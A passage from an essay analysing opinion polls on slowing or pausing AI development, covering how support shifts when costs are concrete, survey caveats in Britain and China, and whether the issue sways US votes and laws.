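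People who agree on slowing AI development may fear different things. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. Someone in the first group might be satisfied with tighter security and rules on use and see little need for a joint limit on training.

### When the cost is specific

Support remains high when the drawback is vague. In September, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 9% opposed them. Most respondents would not notice any harm to themselves from slower development.

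Raising household bills has a much larger effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported building a data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for a pause could also fall if a pause raised household bills. If it fell by the same 25 points, Verasight's 67% would become 42%.

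None of the surveys described here mentioned a personal downside of a pause, such as a smaller pension, a lost construction job or a longer wait for a new medicine. Opponents would certainly raise these in a real debate, and supporters would respond with the harms of not pausing. A fair test of public opinion would need to include both.

### Britain, China and other countries

Finke considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain, but notes that data are scarce for most countries. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a January 2025 YouGov poll in which 60% of British adults favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, commissioned the poll. The question concerned a British law, so the result doesn't show whether people would want Britain to wait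 for the United States and China.

The Chinese public seems much more enthusiastic about AI than the American public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 80% of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI excited them, compared with 34% of Americans. This doesn't measure opinion on a pause, because a person can enjoy today's chatbots and still want the government to prevent superintelligence.

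Chinese answers also need more caution than American ones. Online panels in China tend to miss poorer and rural people. Respondents may avoid criticising a technology that the government promotes, or repeat the official position because they have heard no other.

A survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, received 1,028 valid responses from students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, who mostly expected AI to have positive effects. The researchers recruited the students through online forums that only current students can use, and paid them between 3 and 20 yuan through WeChat. WeChat accounts are usually linked to a person's real identity, so some students may have doubted that their answers were anonymous. Students at China's two most prestigious universities also differ from the wider public, though they are useful to study because many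 future officials and engineers will come from these universities.

Public support would play different roles in the United States and China. An American president needs votes in Congress for most kinds of lasting agreement. Chinese leaders could accept a pause without an election or a public fight in the legislature, and state media could then promote it. A Chinese poll today is therefore weak evidence of how the public would respond to a pause that the leadership had already endorsed.

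### Effects on votes and laws

Most Americans want AI to slow down, but few seem to base their votes on it. In the September poll for Bores's group, AI came last of the 13 issues that voters said they cared about. Bores had lost a race for Congress after the AI industry made him one of its main targets. One race with heavy outside spending doesn't show what voters thought of AI safety, but other politicians may take his loss as a warning.

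Voters who do care about AI have no obvious party to support. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. This may change, since 74% of likely voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become a more important political issue.

The lack of a party divide could help a treaty, which would need votes from both parties in the Senate. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, write that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

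It is hard to show that these opinions have led to any law. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 against blocking state AI laws fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that only 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, but that survey came a year after the vote. The senators' letter asking Trump to consider a mutual pause followed the Hugging Face incident and the company leaders' call, and either could have prompted it without any polling. No Republican senator signed the letter, although 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.
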